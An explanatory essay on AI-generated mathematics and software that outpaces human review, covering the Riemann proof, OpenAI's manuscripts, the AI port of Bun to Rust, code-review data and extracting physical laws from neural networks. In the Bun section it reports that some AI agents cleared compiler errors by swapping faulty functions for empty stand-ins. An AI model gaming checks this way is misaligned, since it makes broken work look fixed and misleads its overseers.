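Alpöge said on 23 November that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version had been a joke. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Some estimates still rely on the joke figure, including ITHome's forecast that the compact edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. In an interview in Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, estimated more cautiously that mathematicians working together could get the proof below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000. The long reconstructions are already close to 1,000 pages.

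Even so, probably nobody had read a complete version by early December. Root.cz reports that no person had yet independently reviewed either of the two long reconstructions in full. Slijepčević says that mathematicians already understand the key elements well and that a professional could now check the whole proof, but that this would probably take several years. Checking the 1,155-page version in three years would mean reading about a page and a half each working day.

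One person may never have to do all the work. Slijepčević's team is collaborating with mathematicians in Princeton, Paris and elsewhere, and a group could cover every page. Each member would understand some parts and rely on colleagues for the others, as mathematicians already do when they cite theorems they haven't checked.

### No guarantee of a short proof

Mathematicians sometimes talk about a "proof from the Book", a proof so elegant that it shows exactly why a theorem is true. Slijepčević says mathematicians agree that Alpöge's proof isn't one, but he believes a simpler proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists. He says there are several elegant partial proofs, each with a gap, and that an idea buried in Alpöge's proof might fill one of those gaps.

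Progress so far gives some support to his optimism. When Sernau's editions came out, a programmer called jychang complained of having already covered about 70 per cent of the proof in 35,000 lines, using a single AI agent on a $100 subscription. At that rate, the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines. Nobody has confirmed the claim, but it suggests that the proof may fit in fewer than 76,000 lines.

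The shortest known proof gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible one. Showing that nothing shorter exists would require ruling out every shorter text. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Nor does every theorem have a short proof. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system of axioms can shorten some proofs enormously, which means that those theorems have only very long proofs in the weaker system. Take a consistent system S that includes basic arithmetic, and consider this sentence:

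> This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

If the sentence had a proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, checking that proof symbol by symbol would give a proof in S that the sentence is false. S would then prove both the sentence and its opposite, which a consistent system can't do. So the sentence is true. It also has a proof in S, which goes through every text with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirms that none is a proof of the sentence. But since the sentence is true, every proof of it in S must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. In a stronger system that assumes S is consistent, the argument above becomes a short proof of the sentence.

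No computable formula can predict from the length of a theorem how long its shortest proof might be. If one existed, a computer could try every text up to the predicted length and so decide whether any given statement was provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this. These results mean that nobody can assume a short statement has a short proof, though they don't show that the Riemann hypothesis is a theorem with only long proofs.

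The length of a proof also depends on what its author can take for granted. The 76,000 lines don't include Mathlib, which has roughly two and a half million. If Lean's developers added the missing theories to Mathlib, the same proof would look much shorter, but it would be no easier to understand for anyone who hadn't learned those theories.

### What a proof is for

Some mathematicians were unhappy that Alpöge had released code without an explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several of their reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing the result. Brian Conrad of Stanford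 called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

These objections resemble the view of William Thurston, a Fields medallist, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do so. Early in his career, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and people were advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He concluded that he had explained too little of the thinking behind his theorems. In his next field he put more effort into explaining it, and many more people joined in.

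Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, asks whether a method can be shown to be natural, so that a mathematician could see how someone might come up with it. The short Lean example about 2ab fails his test in both versions, because neither shows why anyone would think of (a − b)². A teacher could point out that the two sides of the inequality are equal when a = b, which suggests looking for a square that is zero there. The proof is valid without that remark, but a student can use it on the next problem.

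Alpöge gave a reason of this kind for one surprising step, the √X length of the chain of theta lifts. He wrote that the chain has this length because each lift plays the role of a repeated zero in Stepanov's argument, and he asked what else the length could be. A specialist who knows Stepanov's work may find this natural. The rest of the theta tower still needs this kind of explanation, which Alpöge might find hard to supply alone, since he said that Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

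Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, calls what surrounds a finished proof the "penumbra". Mathematicians who spend months on a problem try approaches that fail, learn why they fail, and discover which steps matter and which are technicalities. That knowledge shapes how they write, even when they leave out the failures. Without it, a reader faces a result in which every step looks equally important. Tao expects the Riemann proof to take time to digest, but notes that it at least has a human author people can ask.

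The usual reply is that many people who use a theorem only need it to be true. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* points to hundreds of theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption without learning anything about theta lifts. For instance, the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below a million is off by no more than about 550. The generalized hypothesis implies that a computer can determine whether a 300-digit number is prime using a simple test with fewer than a million trial values.

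This is a good answer to anyone who calls an unread proof useless. It is weaker as an account of what mathematicians gained in November, because most already believed the hypothesis and had been working out its consequences for decades. Faster tests for primes were also in everyday use, and plusbeauxjours rejects the popular claim that a proof would break bank encryption. Much of a proof's additional value was always likely to come from its method. As Saha says, people who understand the proof could extend it, make new conjectures and perhaps open new areas of mathematics.

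Human understanding may not be essential even for further discoveries. Axiom Math announced its extension to other zeta functions nine days after the release, when hardly anyone could have understood the original in full. If AI systems can keep building on one another's formal proofs, further discoveries become a weaker reason for people to understand those proofs. Radziwiłł's point still holds, because he regards answering "why?" as the purpose of mathematics and not merely as a means to more theorems.

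### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Riemann proof had the attention of mathematicians around the world. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 suggests that most machine-written results will have far fewer readers. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results it had not formalised. Superinteressante counts 377 results rather than 722, probably because some results have more than one manuscript.

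One of the results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of zeta stay at least some fixed distance to the left of the line with real part 1. The manuscript had 49 pages. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante, Radziwiłł said he had summarised the argument in half a page. A summary for specialists can omit a great deal, but to write it he had to work out which of the 49 pages mattered. Other work followed quickly, including a November paper, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which cites two of OpenAI's manuscripts on the subject. Its argument excludes zeros with real part above 599/600, a much narrower region than the one above 7/8 that an OpenAI manuscript claims to exclude.

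Another manuscript, on the Hodge conjecture, has been harder to understand. The conjecture is a Millennium Prize Problem about when certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes that are also defined by such equations. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof for CM abelian varieties, a family of these shapes with unusually many symmetries. One specialist said that perhaps nobody understands it. If nobody understands a result that has a Lean proof, mathematicians are roughly where they were with the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November, sure that the theorem is true but not why. Without a Lean proof, they would have no good grounds for believing the theorem either.

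At two weeks per manuscript, one specialist would need about 30 years to study all 722, and no one specializes in all the fields they cover. Mathematicians will have to choose which to read. A Lean proof can confirm that a result is correct, but it doesn't help them decide whether the argument contains an idea worth learning.

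## Software written by AI faster than people can review it

Few programs come with anything like a Lean proof. Programmers usually test a program by running it on chosen inputs and checking for the expected results, and a colleague usually reads each change before it is added to the main program. AI systems now write code faster than colleagues can read it, so software teams have to decide how much code to accept based on tests alone.

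### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year. The account is his own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

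Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he set AI agents to work on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults without seeing the translator's reasoning, and another made the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. On 4 May alone they committed nearly 800,000 lines of code, none of which worked yet. One person would need about a year to read that much at the recommended 400 lines an hour.

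The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Instead of repairing these by hand, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. He says the problem stopped within hours.

Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system, there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms and he had made sure the tests were really running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

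He didn't read all of the million or so lines the port added. He read the translation guide, monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side.

By July the team had found 19 regressions (features that worked in Zig but broke in Rust) and fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, confirmed this by searching his copy of the tool and finding Bun's new version number and the names of 563 Rust files. At the time, other users could get the Rust version only as a preview release.

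Andrew Kelley (2026), Zig's creator, was less enthusiastic about Sumner. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, he recalled that five years earlier Sumner took on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results, although he learned a great deal. Kelley's memory of Sumner is weak evidence about the port. The port's use on millions of devices, by Willison's estimate, is better evidence, at least for the features that Claude Code relies on.

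### Why a port is easier to trust than a new program

Bun's developers had written their tests for a program that already worked, before anyone knew that an AI system would have to pass them. Developers can also use the old program to check behavior that the tests don't cover. If nobody knows what Bun should do with some peculiar file, a developer can give the file to both versions and compare the results. Any difference needs an explanation, but the developer can spot the difference without first working out the right answer. With a new program, somebody has to decide the right answer for every kind of input, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

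The port also kept the old structure almost line for line. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code, so his team didn't have to relearn Bun.

Even so, the regressions show how a faithful translation can go wrong. An assertion checks that something is true while a program runs. Bun's Zig assertions always ran the code inside them, but the Rust equivalent that Claude chose is removed from the released version, along with the code inside it. One assertion contained the instruction that registered a file for live reloading, which updates a web page while a developer edits it. The Zig and Rust lines look almost identical, but with the Rust one, live reloading worked in debugging builds and failed for some users of the release.

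In another case, Claude left a temporary value of 64, which a comment described as a stand-in, where the Zig code had used 2,048. This reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A test with more files would have caught the mistake, as would a person who read that line. The lower limit also exposed a counting error that was already in the Zig code and that Claude had copied accurately.

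### Review at a company that doubled its output

A new feature has no older version to compare it with, so companies depend more on review by colleagues. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks code review at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can discuss before somebody merges it into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

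The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That figure comes from the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, and some of the increase may have come from company-wide changes unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of other developers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them.

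Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from roughly 11 to roughly 99. People commented on about 65 of the 310, compared with 39 of the original 100, which is a much smaller share.

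This did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which he and his colleagues describe as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality when review has become easier to pass. Reverts are more informative, because each one means that somebody noticed a problem after the merge, traced it to a particular change and decided to undo it. A large increase in broken code would probably have produced more reverts. But the revert rate misses faults that developers patch without undoing the change. It also misses code that works but that nobody can explain, at least until someone has to modify it. He and colleagues accept that these measures miss some defects and long-term maintenance problems. They also did not test whether developers understood the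 code they merged.

The extra reviewing may fall mainly on the people who understand a project best. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) found that after the AI tool GitHub Copilot was introduced, core developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and produced 19 per cent less of their own.

### Naur's argument that the text is not enough

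The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' minds, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has the theory of a program can work on it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur would therefore not have expected the code, or any account of it, to contain what these core developers know.

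His main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the annotated code, extensive design notes and access to the original programmers. In several major cases it still proposed clumsy additions that ignored features already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. The original programmers spotted the problem immediately and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made that structure useless.

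Naur believed that programmers know at least three things that their documents can't fully convey: how each part of the program relates to the world outside it, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change it when needs change. To choose a good change, a programmer has to see that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could reduce this sense of similarity to written criteria, any more than they could write down how to recognise a face. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it, and that a new team could not revive the theory from the documents alone.

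Two cases from Naur's own experience and that of his acquaintances can't establish that this is impossible. Better documents or more careful readers might have saved the compiler. Naur compared this kind of knowledge to recognising faces, which computers now do very well, using trained networks rather than written criteria. He may have been right that documents can't contain such knowledge but wrong that only people can have it.

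Naur's argument helps explain why the Bun port was relatively safe. Sumner's team already had a theory of Bun, and the Rust version was similar enough that the theory still applied. If an AI system writes a new program and nobody studies it, no person has ever had its theory, and in Naur's terms the program is dead from the start. The AI system may be able to explain and modify it, but a team that relies on this needs continued access to a capable model. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* mentions that Fable was unavailable because of US export controls when Gergely met Sumner in San Francisco.

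### Do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested part of Naur's claim by experiment. They gave 52 Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once, two short tasks that required it. Half, chosen at random, could ask for help from an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

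The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the other group became better at debugging because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

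Everyone with AI finished both tasks, yet on average they understood less of how their finished code worked. That supports Naur's claim that having the text of a program is not the same as understanding it. But he was writing about large programs that teams maintain for years, and these exercises lasted no more than 35 minutes. The quiz also covered the library, not a program the participants would have to maintain.

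Within the AI group, quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants handed over all the coding and averaged 39 per cent. Two others also had the assistant write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86 per cent. If a larger trial found the same, it would count against Naur's pessimism, because these two learned from code they hadn't written and from a machine's explanations. But only two people took this approach, and they chose it themselves, so the result is no more than a promising hint.

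People may also feel less responsible for code written with AI. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared students who used ChatGPT with students who could use Google but no AI. The ChatGPT group regarded 44.6 per cent of the code they submitted as their own, and the other group 80.8 per cent. Most of the ChatGPT group saw it as at least a contributor, and only 2 of the 29 claimed sole authorship, compared with 13 of the 26 students without it. Feeling ownership of code is different from understanding it, but it still matters because somebody has to answer for a program when it fails.

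### Reading the specification and leaving the code unread

If people can't read all the code, they could spend their time on its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do but not how. Madeline Endres and colleagues have proposed that language models write assertions about what code should achieve, so that developers can review the assertions and inspect less of the code. Shuvendu Lahiri, a computer scientist, similarly wants AI to help people turn their intentions into tests, assertions and formal specifications. Sumner comes close to working this way in practice. To review a million new lines, he used a large test suite and AI reviewers, and corrected the process that generated the code, although he also read a lot of the code himself.

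In the most radical version of the proposal, people read a specification instead of the code. A specification can be much shorter than the program, it can stay the same even if the program is completely rewritten, and a computer can check the program against it. But people leave out requirements they take for granted when they write a specification.

Suppose a clinic keeps a waiting list on which some patients have signed up twice. The clinic asks an AI system for a Python function that removes the duplicates, and a member of staff reviews only the tests:

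```python
def remove_duplicates(names):
    return list(set(names))

result = remove_duplicates(["Zoe", "Ann", "Zoe", "Bo"])
assert len(result) == 3
assert set(result) == {"Zoe", "Ann", "Bo"}
```

Both tests pass every time, because each patient appears once and nobody is missing. But a Python set doesn't keep its members in order, so Zoe, who signed up first, may end up last. The clinic offers appointments from the top of the list, and nobody thought to mention that the order matters. A programmer who read the function would probably notice `set` and ask about it, but someone who read only the tests would have to notice that none of them checks the order. If the clinic had an older program that kept the order, comparing the two on real lists would soon reveal the fault, which is the advantage Sumner had with Bun.

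People also struggle to judge the assertions that are present. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, whether assertions written by language models correctly described what short functions do. Each person saw up to ten examples, half with correct assertions and half with incorrect ones. The programmers recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

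At those rates, if half of the assertions are wrong, about 41 per cent of those that people accept will be wrong. One function in the study returned the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion required the result to keep repeats from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it would have rejected the right answer, [1]. Only 10 per cent of the participants who saw it noticed that it was wrong.

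Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people judged 54.3 per cent of the examples correctly, compared with 62.7 per cent without an explanation. That difference may be due to chance, but people were significantly more confident with the incomplete explanations. Experience didn't predict accuracy either. Endres, one of the people who proposed reviewing assertions, co-wrote this study showing how hard it is to do.

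The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Newer models probably write fewer bad ones, but that wouldn't make people better at spotting those that remain, and a reviewer who rarely sees a mistake may become less careful. The participants could also compare each assertion with the code and a description of its purpose. A reviewer who never looks at the code would have only their own idea of what the program should do.

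Reviewing only the specification is therefore most convincing when the specification is short and people have tested it independently, as mathematicians had with Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Most business software, by contrast, has many requirements that change often, and some of them exist only as habits of its users.

### What source code offers when only machines read it

Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer whom Willison quotes, concluded from the Bun port that programming languages are now interchangeable and that even Rust is expendable. The port is much weaker evidence that source code itself is expendable, because Claude worked from the 1,448 Zig files. Without them, it would have had to infer what Bun does from documents and tests that missed the 19 regressions.

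Source code is also easy to search. Rust programmers must use the word "unsafe" to mark any code whose memory safety the compiler can't guarantee, so Sumner's team can list every use of the word in seconds. He counts about 13,000, covering some 27,000 of the program's 780,000 lines, and anyone looking for memory errors can start with those lines. The Zig version had no equivalent label.

Because each version is text, a computer can show which lines have changed. During the port, a reviewing agent that saw only the changed lines found that the new code would release memory while another library was still using it. The code had compiled without errors. A company can also use the version history to find out when a fault appeared and to undo the change that caused it.

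Repairs can be just as local. After the port, Bun crashed when reading certain text files with an odd number of bytes. The team fixed this by changing an expression so that the program ignored the last byte, as the Zig version had done. The person or AI agent who made the fix had to understand only that part of the program, without rebuilding the rest.

Programs can also analyse code that no person has read. Rust's compiler checks all the code for whole classes of memory error, whether or not a test triggers them. Since the merge, Sumner's team has also been running Bun's parsers, which interpret incoming text, on automatically generated inputs, choosing new ones according to which parts of the code they reach. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude wrote and people reviewed. These methods are good at finding crashes, leaks and breaches of a language's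 rules. They would miss the fault in the clinic's function, which is valid Python and never crashes, unless somebody specified that the patients have to stay in order.

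## Planetary orbits and chess: getting knowledge out of a trained network

A trained neural network consists of millions of weights and a short, ordinary program that runs them, neither of which explains what the network has learned. People who want to learn from a network that predicts or plays well need another way to extract its knowledge. In astronomy, researchers have searched for short equations that reproduce a network's predictions about planetary orbits. In chess, researchers have selected positions that illustrate concepts a network has learned and given them to grandmasters as puzzles.

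### Searching for an equation that fits

Symbolic regression is a search for a short equation that fits a set of numbers. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and a computer adjusts the constants. In symbolic regression, the computer also searches for the form, building equations from variables, constants and operations such as addition and division.

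Suppose the numbers are each planet's distance from the Sun, a, and the length of its year, T. Distances are in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's average distance, and times are in Earth years. Mars is 1.52 AU from the Sun and its year lasts 1.88 Earth years. Saturn is 9.54 AU away and takes 29.5 years. A search might try these equations:

| Equation | Symbols after the equals sign | Year for Mars | Year for Saturn |
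|---|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 1.52 | 9.54 |
| T = a × a | 3 | 2.32 | 91.0 |
| T = a × √a | 4 | 1.88 | 29.5 |
| T = a × √a + 0.0001 × a | 8 | 1.88 | 29.5 |

T = a × a is longer than T = a and fits both planets worse, so the search can discard it. One more symbol gives T = a × √a, which fits both. Johannes Kepler published this relation in 1619. The last equation is twice as long and fits no better. An equation with enough extra terms could match even the errors in the measurements, but it would probably fit the next planet badly.

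The search therefore has to balance error against length. PySR, a free program for symbolic regression, scores each equation by how much it improves on the previous, simpler one, divided by the complexity it adds. Kepler's relation would score well, and the eight-symbol equation would score close to zero. A different scoring rule might rank another equation first, so a person still has to decide which of the leading candidates to believe.

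### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tried to recover this law from NASA's data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The data gave each body's position and velocity every half hour from 1980 to 2013. They trained a network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing.

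Lemos and colleagues trained a network first and then searched for the equation, because searching the data directly would have been very slow. Each body is pulled by 30 others at once, and the team withheld the masses. The number of possible equations also grows rapidly with length. With ten symbols, there are ten billion possible strings of length ten.

The network links all 465 pairs of bodies. For each pair, the same small neural network calculates an interaction from the distance and direction between the two bodies. The program adds up the interactions on each body and divides the total by a number belonging to that body to get its acceleration. This follows Newton's second law, so the number acts as the body's mass. The program also makes the interactions within each pair equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. Training adjusts the small network and the masses together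 until the accelerations match the data.

The trained network predicted orbits well for a few months, but then its small errors built up. Lemos and colleagues recorded what the small network calculated for 500 pairs and ran PySR on the results. PySR tested more than 100 million equations, and the highest-scoring one had the form of Newton's law. It predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. When they replaced the small network with the equation and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. With the new masses, the equation did as well over the three test years as Newton's law with the true masses.

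The extracted equation did better than the network here, although Schwartz holds that a network always outperforms the nameable quantities people extract from it. Gravity follows a short law, and the equation removed the network's errors in approximating it. There may be no comparably short rule for recognising a top quark.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could recover the law only because they had built in so much physics. Besides Newton's two laws of motion, which Newton had to work out himself, they assumed that gravity works the same way in every place and direction, and they chose coordinates and units that made the learning easier. Physicists also knew which equation the method should find, although an earlier version had produced one they didn't know. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes how researchers applied that version to a simulation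 of dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. They obtained a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby cosmic structures.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, left out the built-in physics. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions as long lists. They turned the positions into symbols by dividing each coordinate's range into about 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue the lists as a language model continues a sentence.

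The transformer, which had 109 million weights, learned to predict the planet's position very accurately. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet would not move, and a hundred steps ahead it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

Good forecasts don't require any notion of force, though. Kepler used ellipses to predict orbits decades before Newton explained them by gravity. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics by training it a little further on a related task, with very few examples, and examining how it filled in the rest. Researchers call the patterns a learner favours in such cases its inductive bias. A network that had organised its data around masses, distances and velocities should need only a few examples of the force to work it out in other cases.

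For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the recorded points, and the transformer's forces at the remaining points were poor. They also ran a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems of one star and one planet. They took 9,000 of these for training and tested the network on the other 1,000, having given it the force at two moments in each. PySR then looked for an equation in five random samples of the transformer's answers. It never found Newton's law. Three of the five results were:

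```
F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))
```

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The top and bottom equations don't contain the distance r, so the force on a planet would be the same whether it was next to its star or billions of kilometres away. In the middle equation, the force would keep changing sign as the planet moved outwards.

PySR did not cause the failure. Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with a very simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities. It estimated each force from the two most similar cases in its data. PySR recovered Newton's law from those estimates in all five samples.

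They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that it used no short law at all. PySR returns an equation even when none fits well, so small differences between samples can change which poor equation it returns. The strange formulas are good evidence that the predicted forces don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence about what the transformer does instead.

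The comparison was also uneven, because the simple method had the masses and the transformer had only positions. A planet's orbit reveals little about its mass, since a heavy planet and a light one at the same distance from a star take almost the same time to orbit it. Lemos and colleagues had the same difficulty with Mercury and Venus, because neither has a moon whose motion would reveal the planet's gravitational pull.

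But missing masses can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The transformer only had to point each force at the Sun and make it four times weaker whenever the distance doubled. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the heavier body follows the smaller orbit. The positions in these pairs contain information about the masses, but PySR again found a meaningless equation.

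Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the board game Othello, and the results suggest what the orbit transformer may have learned. When they retrained one network to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, which was all its original training had rewarded. An orbit network could similarly keep enough information to continue a path without containing anything that corresponds to a force.

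Vafa and colleagues also gave three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the orbits in five solar systems with a few forces filled in. Most of the models' estimates of the missing forces were poor. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Changing what the network assumes

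A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), traces the transformer's failure to missing assumptions much more general than Newton's laws. One is that space is smooth. When each coordinate is one of 7,000 separate symbols, or bins, the network has no information at the start of training that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after training, the network's internal arrangement of the bins poorly matched their real positions. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates but kept the bins because they gave better predictions.

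Another assumption is that the next moment depends only on the recent past. The study found that the length of history available to a transformer controlled which kind of model it learned. A network that receives a long stretch of an orbit can fit an ellipse to it, as Kepler did, without calculating a force. With only the last few positions, it has little more than the planet's location and velocity, which are the starting point for predicting motion with Newton's law.

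According to the study, simple assumptions like these are enough for a transformer to learn the right physics. That would make the method useful where nobody knows the laws of motion in advance, whereas Lemos and colleagues already knew them. It would still be hard to know when to stop adjusting the assumptions, because researchers in a new field would have no known answer to aim for, as they had with Newton's laws for orbits.

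### A planet heavier than any in the training data

A written law is useful partly because people can apply it to cases nobody has observed. No planet in Vafa and colleagues' main training set had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, roughly the mass of Jupiter. Suppose an astronomer wants a forecast for a planet ten times that mass, in a circular orbit 1 AU from a Sun-like star.

Newton's laws give the length of the planet's year as T = √(a³/(M + m)), where a is the semi-major axis of the orbit in astronomical units, and M and m are the masses of the star and the planet in solar masses. With a = 1, M = 1 and m = 0.01, T is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995 years. This is 363.4 days, nearly two days less than the Earth's year. The star also moves in a circle, with a radius of about 1.5 million kilometres, and an astronomer could look for this motion through a telescope. The pull between the two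 is ten times what it would be for the heaviest planet in the training set at the same distance.

Vafa and colleagues' transformer can't start this calculation without a list of positions, so somebody would first have to observe or simulate part of the orbit. The transformer would then continue the list, perhaps correctly, but its output wouldn't show whether its predictions were reliable for a planet of this mass. Lemos and colleagues note that their network was accurate only for inputs like those in its training data, whereas the equation they extracted from it should work at any scale.

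Anyone who reads an equation can also see what it leaves out. Kepler's T = a × √a doesn't include mass, so it gives the heavy planet a year of 365 days, and a reader can tell in advance that it would give the same answer for any other mass. A written law can still be wrong in new cases. Newton's law doesn't account for a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century, which astronomers discovered by comparing the law's predictions with observations.

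### Ideas from AlphaZero's games

Nobody has found an equation for good chess, so researchers have looked for ideas that players could learn. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. It uses a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves, and a search to explore how the game might continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be found in the network, although it was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked for concepts that people lacked.

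Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. Suppose AlphaZero had only three internal units, with values of 5, 2 and 7 along the moves it prefers and 5, 4 and 3 along the moves it rejects. A high value in the third unit separates the two, so it is a candidate concept. The layer in which they found many of their concepts has 16,384 units. For each concept, a program looked for a simple combination of units whose value stayed higher throughout the preferred sequence than throughout the rejected ones. It could also look for one that stayed lower, because AlphaZero sometimes chooses a move to avoid something.

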